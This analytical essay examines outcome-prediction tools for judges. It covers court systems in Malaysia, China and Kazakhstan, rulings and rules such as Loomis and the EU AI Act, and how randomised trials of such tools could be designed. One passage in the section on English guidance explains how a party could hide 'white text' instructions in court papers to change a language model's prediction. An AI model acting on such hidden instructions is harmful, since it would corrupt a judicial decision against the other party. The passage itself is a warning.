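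Ash's rule leaves judges alone in evenly split cases, where the law may be unsettled. But a new view of the law may well start with a few judges in cases that their colleagues think are clear. If 20 appeals in 100 would have succeeded before such judges, but half of those judges follow the prediction, only ten succeed. The agency then has fewer defeats to appeal, and higher courts have fewer chances to consider whether the minority is right.

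Crootof accepts that lock-in can be worth having, since societies sometimes choose to make a rule hard to change, as with constitutions. But a robot clerk would be a poor way to do this, because it would preserve whatever most judges happened to be doing when the developer collected the data, including any bias they shared.

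## Courts that have used such tools and the law that applies

Courts in Malaysia, China and Kazakhstan have programs that use past decisions to predict the result of a new case. The programs differ mostly in when the judge sees the prediction and what happens if she departs from it. No court is known to use a robot clerk exactly like the one Ash described, which gives no prediction when the odds are close.

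| Where | What the program predicts | When the judge sees it | If she departs from it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabah and Sarawak, Malaysia | The sentence | Before sentencing | She needs no approval | A count of how often judges followed it |
| Jiangsu, China | The sentence | As a warning, if her own sentence is far from it | In some Chinese courts she must justify it to court leaders | Official figures on time saved |
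| Kazakhstan | The outcome of a civil claim | While she considers the claim | She keeps the final decision | Official figures on settlements |

### Sentencing in Sabah and Sarawak

Magistrates in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, first used a sentencing program in February 2020, in drug cases. The company Sarawak Information Systems had built it with the judiciary, using the courts' electronic case records. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026), a judge enters facts such as the offender's age, occupation, nationality and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The program recommends a sentence based on sentences in comparable cases. Abang Iskandar, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, stressed in GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that the recommendation isn't binding, because the program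 may not account for what is unusual about a case.

GovInsider's list of inputs also includes marital status, gender and past acquittals. If the list is right, the program used information that most judges would consider irrelevant to a sentence. The company removed race, but nationality and occupation may carry some of the same information.

The main evaluation comes from the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank. It found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the rape and drug cases it analysed (MalaysiaNow, 2022). It also thought the training data, which covered only 2014 to 2019, were rather limited.

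A third is low, but hard to interpret. Judges may have felt free to disagree, or the recommendations may have been poor. Without a comparison group like the one in Dane County, we also can't tell how much influence the program had.

In three reported cases, magistrates departed from the program's recommendation twice and followed it once. In 2020 a magistrate sentenced a man for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The program recommended ten months in prison, but the magistrate gave him twelve to deter others. The High Court reduced the sentence without explaining why. In an assault case, the program recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800. In the third case, which reached the High Court in 2025, a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine received the recommended ten months. He argued on appeal that this was excessive, but the High Court upheld the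 sentence because the magistrate had considered the right principles.

The program recommended the same sentence for seven times the quantity of drugs. The offenders' records might explain that, but nobody could tell from the ten-month figure alone. In the third case, the High Court reviewed the magistrate's reasoning, as appeal courts usually do. Under that kind of review, a sentence based on a bad recommendation could be upheld if the magistrate gave acceptable reasons for following it.

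In July 2021 the Malaysian judiciary announced that it would introduce the tool in stages in the lower criminal courts of Peninsular Malaysia. Its recommendations were still based on sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, so a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur would see what a typical judge in a different court system would do. If sentences on the peninsula are normally lower or higher, the tool could bring magistrates' sentences there closer to those in Sabah and Sarawak but make them less consistent with one another, since some magistrates would follow it and others wouldn't.

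The system was still listed among Malaysia's court tools in July 2026. At that time, Malaysia had no rules specifically about AI in criminal proceedings and no compulsory training for judges in using it, although the government was preparing a general AI bill.

### Warnings about unusual judgments in China

Chinese courts have some tools that assist the judge as a clerk would and others that supervise her. In some places, a judge hearing a drunk-driving case selects facts such as the blood alcohol level, and the software shows the average sentence in similar cases, though she can disregard that average. The supervision tools came from the same databases of cases. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some local courts were trying to develop an "abnormal judgment warning" for decisions that differed significantly from those in similar cases.

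A national rule that followed in 2020 requires judges to search for similar cases and decide whether to refer to them, according to the China Justice Observer. At least on paper, judges don't have to follow the cases they find. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025), a study of more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021, disputes the common view that even the Supreme People's Court's official "guiding cases" are binding in practice.

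The high court of Jiangsu province has the best-documented warning system. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), the platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence and issues a warning if the judge's sentence deviates from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold.

That threshold is quite different from the one Ash had in mind, because it depends on how far the judge departs from the prediction and not on how certain the prediction is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program predicts ten months for each of two offences and warns judges about any sentence more than 30% away, which means below seven months or above thirteen. For the first offence, all the judges' sentences fall between nine and eleven months, so none triggers a warning. For the second, their sentences are spread evenly between four and sixteen months, so half trigger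 one. The program therefore warns judges most often where they disagree most, which is where Ash would have left them to decide alone.

The consequences of a warning vary by court. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo 2026), which draws on fieldwork and documents, reports that judges must justify deviations to court leadership before going ahead. Some platforms also propose corrections. A warning can come from comparing a draft with administrative guidelines as well as with earlier rulings, and court authorities often define which cases count as similar. A judge who receives a warning may therefore be departing from what her superiors prefer, even if most of her colleagues would agree with her.

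Under such a rule, a judge can follow the prediction with no extra effort, but to depart from it she must write a justification for people who may influence her career. That would presumably raise the share of predictions she adopts, regardless of how good they are. Some judges in Jiangsu used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe another experimental platform, which drafts whole judgments from templates.

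There is little evidence on whether these tools improve decisions. According to official figures reported by The Decoder, China's smart-court system as a whole cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021. These figures don't separate the effect of the warnings from that of electronic filing and the system's other features, and they don't measure accuracy. The Oxford Institute still listed the Jiangsu platform in September 2025, and Luo describes deviation alerts as part of current practice.

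### Kazakhstan, and projects from 2025 and 2026

Kazakhstan's system is probably the closest in purpose to a robot clerk. *Digital transformation of the judicial system*, which Aslambek Mergaliyev wrote as chairman of the country's Supreme Court, says the system compares judicial decisions, identifies anomalies and predicts the outcome of civil cases. It draws on more than 15 million final decisions and went into full operation in December 2023, though the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026) dates its use from 2022. A judge can consult it when a claim arrives, so it can influence her before she has heard the parties. Only judges and court staff have access.

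The system also shows, as a percentage, how similar each past decision is to the text of the new claim. A judge could easily mistake this percentage for the strength of the prediction. Even if a past case matches 95% of the wording, the one fact that differs might have decided it.

Mergaliyev says a related module for judges who conduct conciliation helped raise the share of disputes that end in conciliation to more than 56% in the capital's court. The increase might reflect good mediation, or parties might be giving up once a judge has told them how such cases usually end. Each settlement also leaves the predictor with one fewer decision to learn from.

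Another Kazakh tool reportedly suggests the "optimal" punishment in criminal cases, and reports link it to a 20% fall in prosecutors' appeals against sentences between 2020 and 2024. But prosecutors would also appeal less if judges had become harsher, so a fall in appeals by both sides would be better evidence that sentences had improved.

For their most routine work, Kazakh courts use programs that apply fixed rules, which is simpler than prediction. To ban a debtor from leaving the country, for example, a judge has to check only that the debt is above a set amount and that the debtor had proper notice. A program checks both in official databases and drafts the order within a minute. Mergaliyev says that robotic tools like this now help with over a third of cases and materials. In cases this clear-cut, a court can program the legal rule directly and doesn't need to estimate what most judges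 would do. This leaves fewer of the easy cases in which Ash expected the robot clerk to save time.

Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* reported that courts in Astana and three regions had tested an assistant that predicts a case's outcome from similar decisions. The rollout was still under way, and the courts were also extending the assistant from civil to administrative cases, which would include disputes between citizens and public bodies.

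South Korea may be the next country to use such a tool. MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025) reports that the judiciary's advisory panel recommended gradually introducing AI support for criminal trials and sentencing, provided that the technology's fairness and reliability are verified first and that judges make the final review. Most other recent projects, such as JudgeGPT in Pakistan, help judges with research or drafting.

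An older French trial was closer to Ash's idea. In 2017 the appeal courts of Rennes and Douai tested commercial software that predicted outcomes, partly in the hope of making decisions more consistent. The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in courts reported that the version they tested added nothing useful to the judges' deliberations. The software sometimes confused words that merely occurred in judgments with the reasons for the decisions.

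Ash's most distinctive rule is to withhold a prediction when it is close to even odds. No published description of these systems includes this practice, so the rule seems to be untested in any court.

### What Wisconsin allowed in Loomis

The COMPAS score in State v. Loomis predicted reoffending, so the ruling applies only by analogy to a tool that predicts what a typical judge would decide. As Laqueur and Copus recount, Loomis mainly objected that he couldn't test the score's accuracy because the company that owned COMPAS kept its formula secret, and that a score based on other people's conduct denied him an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered the first objection by noting that he could check the data behind the score, and the second partly by noting that judges could depart from the score. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

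The Wisconsin court set conditions on using the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. She must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The written warnings mentioned earlier state that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders. They also state that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its developer had designed it for the prison service to use after sentencing.

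A robot clerk could avoid some of those problems, because a court could publish the model and test it on its own cases. But a criminal court would find the first condition very hard to satisfy. A judge can use a risk score to choose the terms of probation without using it to decide whether to send someone to prison. A robot clerk's prediction of "prison, 80%" is about the very decision for which she may not use the score. If another court applied the same condition to predictions of sentences, it would rule out the tool's main use.

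The Loomis ruling on individual assessment also depends on judges using their freedom to depart from the prediction. Bex and Prakken objected to relying on the prediction because the judge knows more about the case than the program does. The ruling meets the legal version of that objection only if the judge takes those extra facts into account. If a court's judges followed the program in nearly every case, including those with unusual facts, a defendant would have a much stronger argument that nobody had assessed him individually.

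### Who has to explain what

In Wisconsin, a judge who uses the score has to show that other reasons support her sentence, whereas in the Chinese courts that Luo studied, a judge has to justify departing from the prediction. This difference probably matters more for judicial independence than whether the prediction is formally binding.

China's official rule sounds much like Ash's proposal. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2022 guidance on AI in the courts, AI may not replace the judge's decision, its output is for reference only, and users can decline its help. But the guidance allows the output to be used as a reference for supervising trials as well as conducting them, so a court leader can use a deviation warning to question a judge without treating the prediction as binding.

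Judicial independence includes independence from the judge's own superiors. A robot clerk is compatible with it if the judge can ignore the prediction without consequences, which in practice means controlling who can see that she ignored it. A court needs a record of predictions and decisions to evaluate the tool, but it could remove judges' names before giving the record to researchers and keep it from whoever decides on promotions. Copus's public list of judges who joined unusual decisions would let anyone see who departed from a prediction, although those judges never saw the prediction.

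Judges also have a duty to give reasons, and a prediction that eight in ten judges would refuse an appeal doesn't explain why the law requires a refusal. Laqueur and Copus point out that people can at least hold a judge to a plausible justification for her decision, whereas a statistical model provides none for the individual case. A judge who saw a prediction would therefore still have to give reasons based on the evidence and the law, whether or not she followed it.

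That safeguard is weaker than it seems, because a competent judge can often write acceptable reasons for either outcome in any arguable case. Luo found Chinese judges who started from a recommended outcome and then looked for precedents to support it. The written judgment might look the same whether or not the judge worked this way. A court could reduce the risk by having the judge note her provisional reasons before she sees the prediction.

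### A party's right to know and answer

In England and Wales, a party might never learn that the judge had seen a prediction. The current guidance for judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), says they don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. It doesn't mention predicting outcomes and was written mainly with chatbots in mind, so it would be a mistake to read it as permission to use predictions without telling the parties.

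A prediction may influence a judge without being recorded anywhere. When she looks up a precedent, by contrast, she will normally cite it in her judgment, and the losing party can argue on appeal that she misread it. Courts in many countries also follow the principle that a party should be able to respond to material that might affect the decision, and a confident prediction about the party's own case seems to be such material.

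To respond usefully, the party would need to see the facts that went into the prediction. In the tribunal where appeals from people who missed a medical assessment nearly always fail, a claimant who saw "missed assessment: yes" on the list could explain that she had been in hospital and that a new regulation covers her. She could also argue that an official had entered a fact incorrectly, or that the program had too few cases like hers. She could make all these arguments without seeing the formula.

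A claimant who learns of the prediction only from the judgment can correct a mistake only by appealing. But if the tribunal sends out predictions before the hearing, some people with good cases will see an 80% chance of refusal and give up. The tribunal could instead send the claimant the facts used in the prediction before the hearing and reveal the probability afterwards. She could then correct them without being discouraged, but the judge would have to wait for the corrected prediction.

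### The EU rules from December 2027

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research and interpret facts and law, or to help apply the law to the facts of a case. This very likely includes a tool that shows judges a prediction of what a typical judge would decide. The category excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments before publication.

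These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used by courts. The original date was 2 August 2026.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. Ash's design would easily meet much of this requirement, since the judge can always ignore the prediction. But the bail research showed that judges who can override a prediction do not necessarily do so when it is wrong. The Act also sets no minimum confidence that a system must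 have before it shows a prediction.

Courts that use a high-risk system to help decide about a person will also have to tell that person they are using it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than the English guidance, but it may still not give the claimant a chance to respond before the judge decides.

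One exemption could favour Laqueur and Copus's proposal over Ash's. A system on the high-risk list doesn't count as high-risk if it only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that picks finished judgments for a second judge to look at might qualify, but a Jiangsu-style warning that arrived while the judge was still drafting would not. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, however, and a program that predicts the result from a claimant's health and work history may well do that.

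Brazil similarly regulates AI in courts by level of risk. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) note in *JudgeGPT* that its rules prohibit courts from using AI to predict reoffending from personality traits and require safeguards for other high-risk uses. That prohibition covers a kind of risk assessment, so it wouldn't by itself stop a Brazilian court from using AI to predict its own decisions.

### France's ban on profiling named judges

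A French law of March 2019 prohibits reusing the identity of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Breaking it carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. The law was a response to companies starting to analyse published judgments, and it protects judges from being ranked or chosen by lawyers who know their habits.

A robot clerk can comply more easily than most legal analytics because it leaves out who the judge is. Testing it is legally harder, because researchers have to compare judges to find out whether a court's judges really disagree or whether a strict judge hears all the housing cases. It's less clear whether the ban would apply to a court that made these comparisons internally, using its own records and coded names, so a court would want that settled before it began.

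### What the English guidance does to the time saving

The English guidance permits a good deal, but it requires judges to read the underlying documents in every case and makes them personally responsible for what they issue in their names. A judge could look at a prediction before reading the file, but she couldn't skip the file even if the program was 95% confident. She would therefore still spend most of the hour or two that Ash hoped to save on a clear-cut case, unless the prediction helped her read faster or a clerk had already done the work.

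The guidance also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots don't produce convincing reasoning. That is probably no longer true of the best models, and a decision predictor doesn't reason about the law anyway. The warning about "white text" is more relevant. People can hide instructions in a document by writing them in white on a white background, where a person won't see them but a computer will read them. If a language model reads the papers and fills in the facts for a robot clerk, a party could try to change the prediction with white text.

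Senior judges' use of AI seems more cautious. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, Colin Birss, the appeal judge who leads on AI for the judiciary, says that once he has finished writing a judgment, he has the judiciary's secure chatbot check it for inconsistencies. The chatbot can improve the judgment, but only after he has decided the case, which avoids most of the questions a prediction raises. A court that adopted a robot clerk would also have to consider the Equality Act when setting its threshold.

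### When people think the procedure is fair

All of these rules depend on a human making the final decision, which seems to reassure the public, perhaps too easily. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

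People usually consider a decision by a machine less fair than one by a human judge. When a human reviewer was added, people considered the two equally fair, even when the reviewer did very little. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

The human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In another American study, Anna Fine and colleagues found that Black participants rated judges' use of AI as more legitimate than White and Hispanic participants did. Ferrari and colleagues think this suggests that some people see AI as a possible check on biased judges. The two results may be compatible, because someone can doubt that a human reviewer adds much fairness and still prefer a judge with an algorithm to a judge without one.

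If people can't tell careful review from a glance at the screen, public acceptance is weak evidence that a court's oversight works. Most people could approve of a prediction tool even if judges confirmed nearly every prediction it made. Complaints might not reveal the problem either, since a claimant who lost would see only that a judge had signed the decision and given reasons for it.

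## What evidence would justify adoption

A court has to look for evidence itself that a prediction tool works before installing it, if complaints and public approval wouldn't expose a bad one. Developers will mostly offer figures for accuracy on past cases. Bex and Prakken call such figures "completely irrelevant" to whether a tool improves judges' decisions, and they ask for experiments with people who decide legal cases. They had in mind programs that explain their predictions in legal terms, but such experiments are at least as necessary for a program that shows only a probability.

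A test on past cases can't justify adopting a robot clerk, but it can rule one out, because a program that can't predict a court's decisions has nothing useful to show the judge. Calling such tests "completely irrelevant" therefore goes a little too far. A court should run the least expensive tests first and continue only while the tool passes.

| Stage | Question | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
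| Predict later cases from earlier ones | Can the program tell cases apart using only what the court has before it decides? | It does no better than always guessing the usual outcome, or it is confident in too few cases to be worth the cost |
| Check calibration, overall and by group | When the predicted probability is 80%, do judges decide about 80% of the cases that way? | A gap remains after recalibration, overall or in one group |
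| Run the program silently | Does it still work on live cases, with facts that court staff enter? | Accuracy drops and nobody can repair it, or entering the facts takes longer than judges could save |
| Run a randomised trial with judges | Do judges who see predictions decide better, or equally well in less time? | They do neither, or a blind panel prefers the decisions of judges who saw nothing |

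A tool that passes one stage may still fail the next. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a tool can predict well without outperforming judges, and it can outperform judges without improving their decisions when they use it as advice.

### Before any judge sees a prediction

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of risk assessments report calibration. Checking calibration by group matters because errors in different groups can cancel out in the overall average. If judges refuse 90% of claimants without lawyers and 70% of the rest, and the two groups are the same size, a prediction of 80% for everyone looks perfectly calibrated overall but is wrong for both groups.

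Small groups are hard to check. In a group of 100 cases, a true refusal rate of 80% can easily be measured as anything from 72% to 88%, and getting within four points takes about 400 cases. The check also compares predictions with what judges did, so a model that reproduces their harshness toward a group will pass.

In silent running, the program makes a prediction for every new case and the court stores it where the judge can't see it. Hospitals call this a silent trial, and Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) give an example of why it is useful in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data. On new patients it was 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model rated every kidney as obstructed.

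The researchers first suspected that the new patients were younger and differed in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for this barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and the retrained model reached about 0.91 on a second batch of new patients. A court could have similar trouble after changing its appeal form or filing system, and no test on old cases would reveal it.

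Silent running is also the time to measure how long it takes to enter the information the tool needs. Kwong and colleagues' program took less than a minute, but its user only had to upload images. An official who has to read a file and enter fifty facts will need much longer. Whoever runs the program should have no part in deciding cases, because they may learn to anticipate its predictions, as the Toronto nurse practitioner did.

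Medicine has no settled method for this stage. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures like AUROC, but far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patients. The evaluations included relatively little about how people would use the tool. mivision, an Australian eye-care magazine, reports that the Project CANAIRI group is writing guidance, and that its lead, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become compulsory in medicine.

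### Measuring quality when nothing proves a decision right

An experiment with judges needs a way to measure whether their decisions improved. In most courts, no later event will show this, and the available measures all miss something important.

The most direct test is to have two judges decide the same case independently and count how often they disagree. This measures how much the result depends on the judge, which the robot clerk is meant to reduce. But judges also agree more often if they follow a wrong prediction. In the earlier example, 100 identical benefit appeals should all succeed, but each judge has an 80% chance of refusing. Two unaided judges disagree 32% of the time. If half of the judges who would have allowed the appeal follow the prediction and refuse it, disagreement falls to 18%, but wrongful refusals rise from 80 to 90.

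Reversals on appeal reflect another court's opinion of a decision, but only in cases that someone appeals. The appeal court may also defer to the first judge or share her bias, and it can take years to rule. Reversals are also rare. If higher courts reverse 2% of all decisions, a trial would need about 10,800 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%.

A panel of senior judges can assess decisions much sooner. The panel members must not know which judge saw a prediction, so staff should remove any mention of the prediction from the reasons. Bex and Prakken cite a precedent from medicine, where experts rated the quality of diagnoses and treatment advice from an early program called MYCIN.

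Even experts often disagree about which judgment is better. In the JudgeGPT trial that Ash ran with colleagues in Pakistan, two experienced lawyers compared pairs of judgments without knowing which came first, and they chose the same one as better 73% of the time. If one judgment in each pair was in fact better, and each lawyer had the same independent chance of spotting it, that chance was about 84%. A majority of three such lawyers would be right about 93% of the time, so a panel is well worth the extra cost, though it can't correct a mistake that its members share.

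The court also has to tell the panel what to look for. In the war crimes experiment by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o followed precedent more faithfully than federal judges did, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that made it a better judge. A panel that marked strictly for precedent would prefer GPT-4o, but one that cared about the justice of the result might not. At least some panel members should come from elsewhere, because members from the same court will probably share its habits.

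Time per case is the easiest to measure and the closest to Ash's original purpose. It doesn't measure quality, since a judge can save time by thinking less. It can also leave out work that has moved to other people, such as the official who enters the facts or the appeal judge who hears more appeals.

I wouldn't combine time saved, agreement, and the panel's assessment into one score. A court could reasonably adopt a tool that saves time if the panel finds the decisions at least as good. It could also reasonably adopt one that raises agreement, but only if the panel's assessment doesn't get worse.

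### A trial of the threshold

Bex and Prakken point out that tests with real users were once more common. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Dutch researchers ran several on programs that helped civil servants decide applications for social benefits. Bex and Prakken think researchers may have neglected such tests since then partly because they can calculate accuracy scores without finding any users.

A trial that shows predictions above the proposed threshold to some judges and not to others would test whether the system works as a whole, but not whether the threshold is in the right place, because no judge would see a prediction below it. Testing the threshold requires the program to make a prediction in every case and a random draw to decide whether the judge sees it, even when the program's confidence is close to 0.5. Researchers can then compare aided and unaided decisions separately among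 cases with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on. The threshold should be set at the confidence level where showing the prediction begins to improve decisions rather than worsen them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found their rule for showing advice in Dane County in a similar way. Their analysis shows that simple rules are easier to estimate reliably than flexible ones, which favors a threshold, one of the simplest rules possible. In medicine, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* uses simulated clinicians to study the effect of hiding bad predictions, and suggests a blinded trial with several groups as the next step.

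The trial also has to allow for Raji and Liu's worry that judges may pay less attention to a tool they see only half the time. Suppose a judge adopts 20% of predictions when she sees them in half her cases, and 30% when she sees them in all. A trial that randomises only by case will measure an effect two-thirds as large as the court would get after adoption. But if judges can act on only a limited number of warnings, a trial that shows warnings in half the cases will overstate the effect.

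Raji and Liu applied such assumptions to simulated judges and the Dane County data. Changing who saw the scores altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. They built the behaviour into the simulation, so this shows only how large the problem could be.

A trial of the threshold has its own version of the problem. Judges who see a lot of near-even predictions may come to think the program is useless and ignore the confident ones as well. A missing prediction also no longer tells them that the case is close. So the court should randomise judges as well as cases, into three groups:

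- Judges in the first group see the prediction in a random half of their cases, at every level of confidence. Their decisions show where the threshold should be.
- Judges in the second group work under the proposed rule and see every prediction above the threshold and none below it.
- Judges in the third group never see a prediction. Comparing them with the second group shows what adoption would do.

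What judges are told about the trial also matters. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision? (2022)*, a study of eight judges and the risk tool used in Dane County, reports that judges were told nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it. One judge took this as a stronger instruction to follow the recommendations than the training had given. The statement was also wrong, because if judges ignore a tool whenever they are free to, the court has learned that it isn't worth buying.

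### How many cases it takes

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, two unaided judges disagreed in 21% of them. If judges adopted about 40% of the predictions they saw above a threshold of 0.75, disagreement would fall to about 16%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is then

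n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of disagreement, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. With 0.21 and 0.16 this gives

7.84 × (0.1659 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 940

Two judges have to decide each case, so the two arms together need about 1,880 cases and 3,760 decisions. A tribunal that hears 5,000 appeals a year would have to decide more than a third of them twice.

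The number of cases needed depends heavily on how much judges respond. If they adopt only 19% of the predictions that would change their decisions, as in Dane County, disagreement falls from 21% to about 19%, and each arm needs roughly 6,300 cases. The court could then conclude very little from a small trial that finds no effect.

Testing each level of confidence separately raises the total again. These figures assume that judges adopt 40% of the predictions at every level:

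| Judges who favour the likelier outcome | Disagreement when neither sees the prediction | Disagreement when both see it | Cases needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 820 |
| 80% | 32% | 21% | 250 |
| 55% | 49.5% | 39% | 380 |

The total is about 1,450 cases per arm if the court oversamples close cases. These make up only 15% of the caseload in the example, so getting 380 of them by random selection would take about 2,500 cases per arm.

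The last row also shows why the court can't use agreement between judges to decide where to set the threshold. Disagreement in the close cases falls by ten percentage points, but it would also fall if the judges all followed the same coin toss. For these cases the court has to rely on the panel. To limit the panel's work, the court can have one judge decide each case with the prediction and another without it, and send the panel only the cases where they differ. If the panel prefers the aided decision 60% of the time, about 190 such cases are enough to distinguish that from an even split.

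All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and they aren't, because the same judges decide many of them. Suppose fixed pairs of judges decide 51 cases each, and a pair sees either every prediction or none. If the correlation between a pair's cases is 0.02, the trial needs 1 + (51 − 1) × 0.02 = 2 times as many cases. Each arm then needs 1,880 cases and 37 pairs of judges. Randomising the cases within each pair avoids most of this increase, because each pair's cases with predictions are compared with its own cases without them, but it brings back Raji and Liu's problem.

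Few single courts could include 148 judges in a trial, though a national system might. The JudgeGPT trial had more than enough judges, but the tool was in demand, so the judicial academy asked that most of them get it along with the training. For outcomes measured per judge, comparing the 1,197 judges in that group with the 182 who had no tool is about as precise as comparing two groups of 316, which would have needed fewer than half as many judges. Before starting its own trial, a court should also arrange to record time and results for each judge, which Pakistan's records didn't include.

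### Standards that courts could borrow

For such a trial, courts can use two checklists that medical journals have long expected researchers to follow. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement (2025)* covers the protocol, which researchers write before the trial, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists 30 items for the final report. A court's protocol should name the main measure of quality and specify how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful success. Imai and colleagues found that whether the judge or the tool in Dane County did better depended on the weights given to the two kinds of error, so a court that set the weights after seeing the results could determine which one did better.

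*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items for trials of AI, known as CONSORT-AI. Most would suit a court with little rewording. Researchers have to report which version of the program they used, where the input data came from, how they handled missing data, what the program showed, and how people were supposed to act on it, including any thresholds. They also have to analyse the program's errors or explain why they didn't. The checklist doesn't cover programs that keep learning during use, so a court that wants to follow it should freeze the model until the trial ends.

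The checklists make a trial easier to judge, but a badly designed trial can still satisfy them. Medicine's written standards are a better model for courts than its usual practice, because researchers don't always follow the checklists and most medical AI never reaches a trial. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials and found that the median one reported 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, but that trials often omitted items such as the program's version. HealthDay (2026) reports a study which found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

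### Whether it is fair to randomise

Many people will object that a claimant's benefit shouldn't depend on a researcher's random draw. The usual reply is that it already depends on chance, because many courts assign cases to judges at random, and studies of asylum cases that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found extreme differences between judges.

This point is fair but incomplete. Some luck in the choice of judge is hard to avoid because somebody has to hear the case, but running a trial of the predictions is optional. The trial would also make some claimants lose cases they would otherwise have won. Suppose a claimant has a 20% chance of success before an unaided judge, and the prediction is that she will lose. If judges who disagree with a prediction adopt it 40% of the time, her chance falls to 12% when the judge sees it. Among 100 claimants like her, eight more would lose.

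The better argument for a trial is that if the court adopts the tool without one, every such claimant faces the 12%, and nobody finds out whether the eight extra refusals were corrections or mistakes. In a trial, half of those claimants get the procedure they would have had anyway. This argument holds only while informed people don't know which procedure is better, so someone independent of the court and the developer should watch the results and be able to end the trial early if they become clear.

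The court can also reduce the risk. It could begin with closed files, where no decision affects anyone. But judges deciding closed files don't have to worry about blame, and the Kentucky bail study suggests that blame affects how they use a recommendation. In a live trial where two judges decide each case, a third who hasn't seen the prediction could settle their disagreements. In the example, the third judge would be needed in about 350 of the 1,880 cases, and every case would get more judicial attention than usual.

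Consent is a harder problem. In Pakistan, the participating judges gave informed consent, and ethics boards in Zurich and Karachi approved the trial. A United Nations report quoted in the paper praised such studies, provided they take place under judicial supervision. But litigants have more at stake than judges. If a tribunal asked each claimant for permission, those who expected an unfavourable prediction would tend to refuse, and the cases left in the trial would no longer represent the tribunal's ordinary cases.

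Ben-Michael and colleagues' method also requires that the person affected doesn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a party's right to respond to it. A tribunal could tell every claimant about the experiment and use the compromise described earlier, in which claimants correct the facts before the hearing and learn about the prediction only afterwards. Benefit appeals suit this experiment better than sentencing does, because a tribunal that discovers a mistake can order the agency to pay the arrears, while a court can't give back time spent in prison.
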